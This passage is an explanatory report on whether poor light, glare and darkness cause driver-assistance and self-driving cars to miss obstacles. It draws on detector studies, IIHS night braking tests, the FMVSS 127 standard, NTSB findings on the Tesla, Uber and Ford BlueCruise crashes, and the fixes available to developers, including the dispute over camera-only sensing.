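| Detector | Average score before | Average score after | Share above 0.5 before | Share above 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

Retraining alone raised Faster R-CNN's average to 0.80, so removing the flare as well added almost nothing. Flare removal without retraining did not raise the average for any of the three detectors, so an image that looks better to a person is not necessarily easier for a detector. Four existing flare-removal methods did no better with Faster R-CNN, which averaged between 0.44 and 0.59 on the images they processed.

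The benefit also depends on the threshold. With YOLOv3, the share of detections above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with that threshold would have detected the cars less often after the correction. Combining the output of two detectors could also add false alarms, which none of the study's five metrics measures. Speed may be a problem too. The Tesla camera produces a frame every 28 milliseconds, and on one of the graphics cards tested, the corrected YOLOv3 took 26 milliseconds per frame and the corrected Faster R-CNN took 37.

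Feldman and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to Tesla's own detectors, and they had no access to carmakers' computers for the speed tests. They also couldn't tell from recorded video whether a car would have braked. When they reported the results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. This reply makes it more credible that production cars have the problem, but it does not confirm the researchers' explanation.

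### Night braking tests on a track

A track test with a production car covers everything from the camera to the brakes. The insurance institute IIHS tested 2022 models for its first nighttime ratings of pedestrian braking. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists four with the top rating: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. The cars that received no credit barely slowed, or did not slow at all, in multiple scenarios with both low and high beams.

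In a later IIHS study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) varied the pedestrian's clothes and the street lighting. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. It wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show a walking person's movement. Lighting towers set the light at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams with every combination of clothing and lighting, and high beams only with black clothing and no street lighting.

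| Result | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all trials | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Speed reduction: black clothes, low beams, no street lighting | None | 30% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: black clothes, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all but one trial |

The Forester hit the mannequin only once, when the mannequin wore reflective strips under 10 lux of lighting. Even then the car slowed by more than 80%, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*. That collision was 2% of the Forester's trials, which implies about 50 trials, or roughly four for each combination of clothes and lighting. That is enough to establish the large difference between the Forester and the other two cars, but four trials are too few to estimate a small failure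 rate for any one combination.

Short headlight range is unlikely to explain the collisions. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 0.7 g. Even the weakest low beams in the IIHS headlight tests lit 125 feet (38 metres) of road. The mannequin entered from the side, where the beam may have been weaker, but the Forester stopped under the same test conditions. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate, or that the detection algorithms may be too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night.

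Reflective strips make a pedestrian easier for a human driver to notice, but neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for a pedestrian wearing them. More street lighting improved the CX-5's braking for a pedestrian in black, and the CR-V slowed somewhat for a pedestrian in black or white clothes under 10 or 20 lux.

According to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the CR-V previously earned "advanced", the second-highest IIHS night rating, and the Forester earned "superior". The dummies in the rating test wore black shirts and blue trousers, so a good rating may be poor evidence of how a car responds to pedestrians dressed differently.

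Crash data show a similar weakness at night, which makes it less likely that the night failures on the test track are just a product of the set-up. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The track results are still not crash rates, because the trials used a fixed share of each outfit and lighting level, which may not match real traffic.

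### What the US braking standard requires at night

A federal standard, FMVSS 127, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks in the United States. Its dark tests take place at no more than 0.2 lux, excluding the car's own lights, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation. Testers run them once with low beams and once with high beams. The car must warn the driver and then avoid any contact with an adult mannequin in three situations:

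| Mannequin | Car's test speed |
|---|---|
| Crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h |
| Walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h |

Two recent cars, the CR-V and CX-5, would probably have failed the crossing test on low beams. In the IIHS study, neither stopped for a mannequin in black at 40 km/h without street lighting.

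Several other tests take place only in daylight. These include a pedestrian crossing from the left, a child stepping out from behind parked cars, and every test with a vehicle ahead. A car can therefore pass without having to stop for a parked vehicle in the dark, with or without flashing lights. The two tests for false braking also take place in daylight.

The standard also prohibits testing when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel, either ahead or behind. It prohibits testing in rain, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. These limits make results easier to repeat, but a car whose camera fails in evening glare could still pass every test.

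NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029 to comply. An industry group challenged the standard in court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 1, 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, so the 2029 deadline remains in force for now, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology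 "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

NHTSA had already postponed another source of public test results, an update that will add pedestrian braking to its consumer rating programme. In September 2025 it delayed the update from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, according to Shepardson (2025). Carmakers had complained that the agency had not published some of the test procedures they needed.

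## In which crashes did lighting contribute to a missed obstacle?

Investigators have rarely shown that difficult light alone caused a car to miss an obstacle. In most well-documented crashes at night or against a bright sky, the software had a weakness that would have mattered in any light, such as a rule to ignore stationary objects at high speed. The driver was also usually not watching the road. The most detailed evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall.

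### Williston and Tempe

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a truck's trailer that was crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, was steering and controlling the speed. It was the first fatal US crash of a car under partial automation, according to *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, a speech by NTSB chair Homendy.

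In a statement that June, Tesla blamed the light, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". A camera could plausibly miss the trailer this way, since a sunlit white surface can be about as bright as the sky behind it. The light does not explain why the radar failed to trigger braking, because radar works equally well against any background. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead road signs.

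The NTSB's 2017 report on the crash emphasised that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path, and that its collision warning and automatic braking mainly addressed vehicles ahead travelling in the same direction. If so, the car might well have hit a dark trailer too. The NTSB also criticised the driver's reliance on Autopilot. Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two later crashes of Ford cars.

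A second crash makes the bright sky a weaker explanation. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in a sequence that Homendy says closely resembles Williston. It happened shortly before sunrise, so the sky behind the trailer was not brightly lit. The car was a newer model with different hardware, so the comparison is inexact, but the crash shows that Autopilot can miss a crossing trailer without a bright sky behind it.

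On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's 2019 report. At about 44 mph (71 km/h), the car was then roughly 110 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 0.7 g, it could have stopped in about 38 metres. Darkness had been the suspected cause, and in the dashcam video that police released, Herzberg seems to emerge from the dark just before the impact.

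The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a one-second delay, which Uber had added to prevent false alarms, held back the braking.

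The NTSB named the safety operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. Darkness may have made Herzberg harder to classify from the camera images, but lidar and radar detected her early enough. Better night vision would not have removed the delay or restored the discarded positions.

### Teslas on Autopilot at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes while using Autopilot or adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The agency wrote in its opening summary that most of the crashes happened after dark, without giving an exact share, and that the scenes had features such as emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered 830,000 vehicles. An engineering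 analysis is the final stage before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall (Fortune, 2022).

Darkness and flashing lamps could plausibly have contributed to the crashes. Feldman and colleagues found that in the dark, flashing lamps could make a detector's confidence that it had detected a parked car rise and fall with the flashes. But according to NHTSA's 2022 summary, collision warnings came on just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic braking intervened in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected something, but too late. Either flare that interrupts detection or software that is slow to brake for any stationary object could produce this pattern.

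One crash of the same type happened in full daylight. On a January morning in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked on a motorway in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla had just changed lanes, and Autopilot was accelerating into the gap. Darkness cannot explain this miss, and the flashing lights are a weaker explanation than they would be at night, because they add less light relative to the surroundings.

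The drivers also had time to react. In crashes with video, NHTSA found that the emergency scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. CNN reports that in 37 of 43 crashes with detailed logs, drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second, although this does not prove that they were looking at the road.

NHTSA examined 956 Tesla crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people, according to a repost of The Verge's report. The agency concluded that drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, and Tesla's December 2023 recall addressed driver engagement rather than the perception model. NHTSA did not determine how many of the missed obstacles were due to lighting.

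### Two Fords at night: what happened

The best-documented night crashes involve Ford's BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Within eight days in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary cars, and three people died. Each Mach-E had a forward camera and radar but no lidar. The NTSB found no sign that the driver or the car had braked or steered to avoid either crash.

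The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), slightly above the limit, when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The weather was clear, and streetlights lit the whole carriageway. The road was straight, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed.

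Investigators found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's bulbs. Filaments stretch when a lit bulb suffers a sudden impact, so a brake light or parking light was on when the Ford hit the Honda. Police later filmed one of the Honda's hazard lights flashing. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." In the five seconds before the crash, the driver had looked at the road for a total of one second, in three short glances away from the navigation screen.

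The second crash was in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). The road had streetlights, but police photographs show little direct light at the point of impact. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen.

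### What the Fords' sensors reported

In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the camera images and object detections recorded nothing about the crash. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but never sent a braking command because, according to NTSB, the system did not detect a hazard. It is not known whether the failure was in the camera, the radar or the step that combines their data.

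The same module did work in Philadelphia. It recorded the closest vehicle that the combined camera and radar system identified in the Ford's path:

| Time before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | What the system reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–1.8 seconds | 64–57 m | A moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra |
| 1.6–0.6 seconds | 51–19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4–0.2 seconds | 15–8 m | A stationary vehicle, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
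| 0 seconds | 0 m | A stationary vehicle, with confidence 0 out of 5; collision warning requested |

Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The camera system never reported a threat. The NTSB therefore thinks the late detection probably came from the radar, and radar alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

Darkness may well have contributed to the camera's failure. But an image saved one second before the impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet (30 metres) away and the apparent shape of a person beside it. The image has only 120 by 160 pixels, far too few to judge what the perception model received, but it shows that the camera was collecting usable light from the car by then. A lack of light alone therefore probably doesn't explain any failure to identify the Elantra in that last second.

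Identifying it then would not have prevented the crash. Even with prompt automatic braking, a car at 72 mph needs about 300 feet (92 metres) to stop, nearly 100 feet more than the average low beam lit in the IIHS tests. At the 45 mph limit, the car would have needed about 130 feet. Tail lights and reflectors can make a car visible well beyond the reach of the headlights, but the Ford was going too fast to stop for anything that only its headlights could reveal.

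The Ford's checks for a blocked camera returned normal values throughout, so a system relying on them would not have warned the driver or slowed the car. Such checks may not treat an ordinary dark road as a fault.

The car that swerved may also have contributed to the crash by hiding the Elantra until shortly beforehand, and it would have hidden the Elantra just as well by day. NTSB had only two seconds of data, so it could not determine when that car had changed lanes. In the San Antonio crash, a witness had also changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but too far ahead of the Ford to have blocked its view until the last moment.

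### Why the Fords might have failed by day too

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in BlueCruise not to slow down for stationary objects at high speed. The threshold was 62 mph (100 km/h) according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), and 65 mph according to NTSB. Both Fords were travelling faster than either figure. Ford wanted to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges, since sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. The rule depends on speed and on whether the sensors have ever detected the object moving, not on light, so the cruise control would not have braked for the Honda or the Elantra at noon either.

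Automatic emergency braking is a separate function, and it could still have reacted. The owner's manual says that it can detect vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, but warns that it has limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary car in such circumstances. Its reasons included night, high speed, the stationary target and nearby vehicles changing lanes, but it did not say how much each contributed.

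The Mach-E did well in tests with a stopped car ahead, but the automatic braking tests went no faster than 50 mph (80 km/h). The crashes differed from the tests in both speed and light, so good results at lower speeds do not show that darkness contributed to the crashes.

### The official findings on BlueCruise

On March 31, 2026, the NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It blamed distraction and overreliance on automation in both, and also alcohol in Philadelphia. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed speeding and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors, but not the missed detection.

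The NTSB addressed light in only one of its 20 findings, which states that the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and night was likely outside the capabilities of the Ford's warning and braking systems. The NTSB did not separate the effect of night from the effects of the other two conditions. It also ruled out highway factors in San Antonio, after noting that the road had appropriate lighting.

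According to the same finding, the new US braking standard, FMVSS 127, addresses these circumstances, but this overstates its coverage of darkness. The standard's tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight, as the previous section explained. Above 62 mph, it requires the brakes to activate but sets no minimum speed reduction. Braking can still save lives when it doesn't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculates that a car braking at 1 g from 74 mph, starting 146 feet from a stationary car, would hit it at about 39 mph.

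NHTSA gives light a slightly larger role. In January 2025, the agency opened an engineering analysis, EA25001, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. Its analysts had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving Fords with BlueCruise or a related system. Besides the two fatal crashes, they found four in which a Ford hit a slow or stopped vehicle or another stationary object. In other reports, owners said they had to brake hard because the cruise control did not slow for a vehicle ahead, or that emergency braking had activated.

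NHTSA says that difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in night lighting appears to be a factor in the collisions and in several near misses. It made this preliminary judgement when it opened the analysis, which was due to include vehicle tests. The investigation was still pending when the NTSB published its findings.

It is less clear whether a later version of BlueCruise would have done better. Both cars were running version 1.0. Shepardson reports that Homendy said at the March hearing that the fatal crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version. Homendy's remark deserves some weight because it came from the head of the investigating agency. However, the NTSB's written findings do not include this conclusion, and the final report does not describe a test of a newer version in the same conditions. The remark also does not show whether the newer version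 detects stationary cars better at night.

### Openpilot, robotaxis and other countries

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance software, which owners can add to many existing cars. The investigation followed five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles that killed three people and injured up to 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA is concerned that openpilot may fail to detect or respond to slow and stationary vehicles. Published accounts of the investigation do not mention lighting as a suspected cause.

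Flashing lights may have contributed to one of the five crashes. In February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, does not give the time of day. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. Comma.ai, which develops openpilot, warns that stationary vehicles can affect the system's cruise control. It also limits how hard openpilot can brake, and both limitations apply in any light.

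The public record on robotaxis is limited. NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that some cars had failed to slow for stopped vehicles or had hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Shepardson (2026), in *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*, quotes NHTSA as saying that the cars' performance may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". This suggests problems with driving decisions at least as much as with perception, and neither account mentions light.

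Two robotaxi incidents involved limited visibility, but neither shows that a car missed an obstacle because of the light. In August 2023, a fire truck hit a Cruise robotaxi at a San Francisco junction at night. Cruise said that its car had identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, but that buildings had hidden it until then and that the truck was in the oncoming lane. In the other incident, smoke caused a visibility problem for a Zoox robotaxi.

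There is even less evidence from outside the United States, and much of it comes from manufacturers. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at a motorway work zone in China at night, and three people died. According to the timeline Xiaomi published, the car was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within another few seconds at about 97 km/h. Darkness could explain why the system detected the barrier too late, but the timeline does not show what the camera recorded or how the system would have responded by day.

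Data is also missing in the United States, where federal rules do not require cars to record what a driver assistance system detected. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of safety systems such as automatic braking for the 30 seconds before a crash. Those records would help, but they would not preserve the camera images. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

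Crash counts are also hard to compare between manufacturers. Tesla submitted about 85% of all driver assistance crash reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but NTSB suspects that other companies' crashes are underreported, partly because their cars do not automatically notify them of crashes. Even Tesla's reports may reveal little about the light or the sensors. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. NHTSA's investigation of nine Tesla crashes in reduced visibility, covered in a later section, is a partial exception.

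### Would the same system have seen the obstacle at noon?

To judge whether lighting contributed to a crash, it helps to ask whether the same system, at the same speed, would have detected the same obstacle at noon. In Tempe, the car detected the pedestrian in the dark, and the faults that followed would probably have caused problems at noon too. The Fords' cruise control was designed in a way that would have made it ignore the stationary cars even at noon. Nobody has published a comparison of the Fords' emergency braking in daylight and darkness that would show whether lighting mattered.

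Because detection varies from one approach to the next, a single run at noon is not enough. Testers would need to repeat the approach many times in each kind of light and compare the shares of misses. If the system misses a share *p* of obstacles in the dark and *q* at noon, and darkness never helps, then

share of night misses due to darkness = (*p* − *q*) / *p*

Suppose a car failed to brake for a stationary target in 95 of 100 runs at night and in 80 of 100 at noon. Darkness would then account for 15 of the 95 night failures, or about 16%. If the car had failed in only 5 of the noon runs, darkness would account for 90 of the 95, or about 95%. The night result is the same in both cases, so testing only at night cannot show how much darkness contributed.

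Even an exact count of crashes after dark is poor evidence that lighting contributed to them, because the count has to be compared with how often cars drove at night. Suppose 70% of crashes at emergency scenes happened at night. If 70% of all passes by such scenes were also at night, the risk per pass would be the same as by day. If only 40% were, the risk per pass would be three and a half times as high at night as by day.

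Even a higher risk per pass would not prove that the sensors performed worse. Drivers are more likely to be tired or drunk late at night, as in Philadelphia, so they may catch fewer of the system's misses even if it misses obstacles no more often than by day.

For the BlueCruise crashes, a fair test would use a Mach-E with version 1.0 and a stationary target car, at 45 mph and at 72 mph, by day and by night, with the target's lights on and off. This would separate the effects of speed and darkness, which the NTSB's finding combines. If the car stops reliably at noon but not at night, better cameras or more training on night images might help. If it also fails at noon because of a speed rule, updating the perception model will not fix the failure unless Ford also changes the rule.

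## What can developers change after a lighting failure?

When difficult light causes a car to miss an obstacle, developers can retrain the perception model, feed it raw sensor values, lower its detection threshold, fit better sensors, restrict where and when the car drives, or improve the car's detection of degraded sensing. Most of these changes can reach existing cars as an over-the-air update, but new sensors cannot. If an obstacle left no usable trace in the sensor data, no change to the model will find it, so the car has to detect that its sensors are not capturing the scene adequately.

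### Retraining on similar scenes

To retrain the model, engineers first search for more examples of the scene it got wrong. If a car missed a pedestrian in front of a low sun, they look through fleet recordings for other people against the sun. Searching the model's own detections works poorly, because they omit the people it missed. Engineers can instead look for indirect signs, such as a driver braking hard when the model detected nothing on the road, or a pedestrian detected only at ten metres. They can narrow the search further by time of day and the car's heading.

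Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated version of this process. Software searches millions of miles a week for poor driving, other models label the relevant recordings, and engineers retrain the driving software and check it in simulation. Waymo does not say how much this typically improves detection. Lidar can help with the labels by locating a pedestrian whom the camera barely shows. IT之家 reports that Sterling Anderson, the chief product officer of General Motors (GM), also argues that training lidar and cameras together speeds up improvement.

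Developers can also give rare scenes more weight in training. Suppose 2% of the training images show strong glare. Training reduces the model's average error, and glare images have about 2% of the weight in that average. If each glare image counts ten times, their share rises to 17%, leaving less weight for all other images. The model may then improve in glare but regress slightly in ordinary daylight. If most of the glare images come from a few streets, the model may also learn the look of those streets rather than how to handle glare in general.

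Where real images of difficult light are scarce, developers can alter daytime ones. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) darkens images and amplifies their noise to imitate low light, and adds halos, streaks and ghost reflections to imitate glare. Aher uses the altered images to train a degradation detector, but developers could also use them to train a perception model. The original labels remain correct because the alterations don't move the objects.

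Artificial glare may be too mild, though. In Aher's tests, a standard detector called YOLOv8 lost less than 20% of its score to glare, even at the highest severity. In one comparison by Feldman and colleagues, real emergency lights cut another detector's score for a car from 0.98 to 0.03. The detectors and measures differ, so these results are only loosely comparable, but a model trained only on mild glare may learn little about real glare.

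In published studies, retraining has improved detection substantially but has not fully solved the problem. Retraining accounted for almost all of the improvement that Feldman and colleagues achieved with Faster R-CNN. Extra training data also helped the camera detector in the motorway work zone at night, but lidar alone still performed far better.

A developer could also keep separate model parameters for different conditions. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Elon Musk says that regional parameters could be useful in places with heavy snow. A separate set for darkness would leave daytime performance unchanged as long as the car switched sets at the right moment, which would be difficult at dusk and in tunnels.

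### Raw sensor values

Before the perception model receives an image, the camera normally removes noise, balances the colours and compresses the brightness range, mostly to make the picture look good to people. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these steps can discard details that a detector needs. Noise removal, for example, can erase fine structure in dark areas.

Raw values are proportional to the light that reached each pixel. An 8-bit picture has 256 brightness levels per colour, while 12-bit raw data has 4,096. Tone mapping can give a pedestrian the same value as a slightly brighter wall. In 12-bit raw data, the wall might have a value of 400 and the pedestrian 380, although noise could still hide the difference. *Dark-ISP* (2025), a method for detecting objects in low light, relies on this extra detail.

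Wang and colleagues compared raw and processed images using AODRaw, a set of 7,785 photographs taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. Their method, ILLRAW, adds a small input stage to an existing detector. The stage estimates how bright each region is and handles green separately from red and blue, because green usually keeps more detail in dark areas and saturates sooner in bright ones. The scores are mean average precision out of 100:

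| Detector | Input | All conditions | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | Processed | 18.4 | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Raw | 18.1 | 20.6 | 16.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Raw with ILLRAW | 23.3 | 26.7 | 20.9 |
| Deformable DETR | Processed | 16.6 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| Deformable DETR | Raw | 20.5 | 23.9 | 18.5 |
| Deformable DETR | Raw with ILLRAW | 22.3 | 25.4 | 20.1 |

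Raw input alone clearly helped only Deformable DETR. ILLRAW helped both detectors, but more in normal light than in low light, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 4.9 to 5.8 points for Cascade R-CNN and from 3.1 to 5.3 for Deformable DETR. On this evidence, raw input can improve a detector overall, but it does not specifically correct poor performance in low light.

On another dataset, which contains only real low-light photographs, a third detector scored 59.4 with processed images, 58.5 with raw ones and 62.3 with ILLRAW. Wang and colleagues also tested overexposed images, where ILLRAW scored 88.5, compared with 88.7 in normal light. But those images were artificial, so the small drop is weak evidence of how ILLRAW would perform with real sun in the lens.

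Raw input cannot recover detail in pixels where all the colours have saturated. If only green has saturated, red may still show an object's outline, as in one of Wang and colleagues' examples.

*SimROD* (2025), another method for raw images, lists the shortage of training samples among the difficulties of using them. A carmaker that has stored only processed images would have to collect new recordings. It can switch to raw images through a software update only if the camera can send raw values to the car's main computer.

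### A lower detection threshold

Lowering the threshold is the quickest change, because it needs no new training. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that an obstacle is real, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of braking for nothing, then braking is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 1%. Setting the model's confidence threshold to 1% may not achieve this, because a confidence score is not a true probability and the same score can mean different things in clear light and in glare.

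Rare errors also add up because a camera records so many frames. At 36 frames per second, it records 129,600 an hour, so a false detection in one frame out of 100,000 would occur more than once an hour. The tracker filters out most brief errors, but a false detection caused by a shadow or an overhead sign can last long enough to get through. Ford's rule on stationary objects and Uber's one-second delay both served to prevent the needless braking that such errors can cause.

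A lower threshold helps most with obstacles that score just below the old one. It would not have helped with the car that scored 0.03, because a threshold low enough to detect it would also let through a great many false boxes. As a compromise, developers could lower the threshold only in bad light and have the car respond to weak detections by slowing down rather than braking hard. The car would need a way to detect bad light.

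Developers can also make the mistake of filtering out too much sensor data. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes a robot navigation method that ignores distance measurements made unreliable by glare, which reduces the number of false obstacles on the robot's map. But when most of the view is unreliable, the robot may leave real obstacles off the map as well.

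### Better cameras and other sensors

A better camera can record detail that the old one lost. Waymo (2026) says the 17-megapixel cameras on its latest robotaxis can pick out details in deep shadow while facing high beams or emergency lights. Its announcement gives no dynamic range in decibels, and a wider range would not remove flare inside the lens. The cameras also have built-in cleaning systems, which should help in low sun as well as in rain, since dirt on the lens scatters sunlight. *How can self-driving cars see better?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on research into sensors modelled on the human eye, which could help cars cope with changes in light.

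Adding lidar or radar gives the car information that does not depend on the camera's image. Waymo (2020) said that its lidar could identify objects on moonless nights and when the car was driving into the sun. The claim about darkness is consistent with how lidar works, because it emits its own light. In the outdoor test described earlier, however, performance in the sun varied between lidars.

GM plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a new driving system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, but that will not help cars already on the road. A manufacturer that has sold millions of cars with only cameras has to improve them through software or pay to refit them.

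### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on cameras alone. It announced in 2021 that it would remove radar from new cars, and Tesla (2025) describes its approach to autonomy as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". Elon Musk compares this to human driving, which relies on eyes and a brain. According to New India Abroad, Tesla vice-president Ashok Elluswamy says the cameras already provide enough information and the remaining problem is extracting it with better AI.

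Cost is another argument for cameras. On the 2025 earnings call, Musk estimated that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, replied that lidar prices are falling quickly.

According to Teslarati, Musk also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to decide which data to use when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. The problem can be real. In the work-zone tests by Xie and colleagues, adding cameras to lidar lowered the night score after unsuitable training, but not after training that included the work zone. This suggests that developers can often solve the problem without removing a sensor. Relying on cameras alone ends the disagreement but leaves the cameras' own errors, with no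 other type of sensor to help detect them.

In the same statement, Musk said Waymo couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflicts. Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing there with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo was reporting fully autonomous driving on a growing network of freeways.

Dolgov accepts that cameras can roughly match human drivers and are a reasonable choice for driver assistance, but argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving well before a car becomes much safer than a human driver. Dolgov showed scenes in which the camera image was almost useless but lidar was clear, including children chasing dogs across an unlit street. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that such cases occur but not how often.

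Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that in training, the company's models perceived their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Axios gives no figures for the difference. GM's Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, says removing cheap radar is a strange article of faith that ignores physics. Waymo and GM have a commercial interest in this view, and Tesla has one in the opposite view.

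Accounts conflict over whether Tesla's cars became safer after it dropped radar. Musk says turning it off improved safety. Former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts told *The Washington Post* that crashes and near misses increased, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Neither account includes crash rates that would separate the effect of removing radar from that of other changes to the cars.

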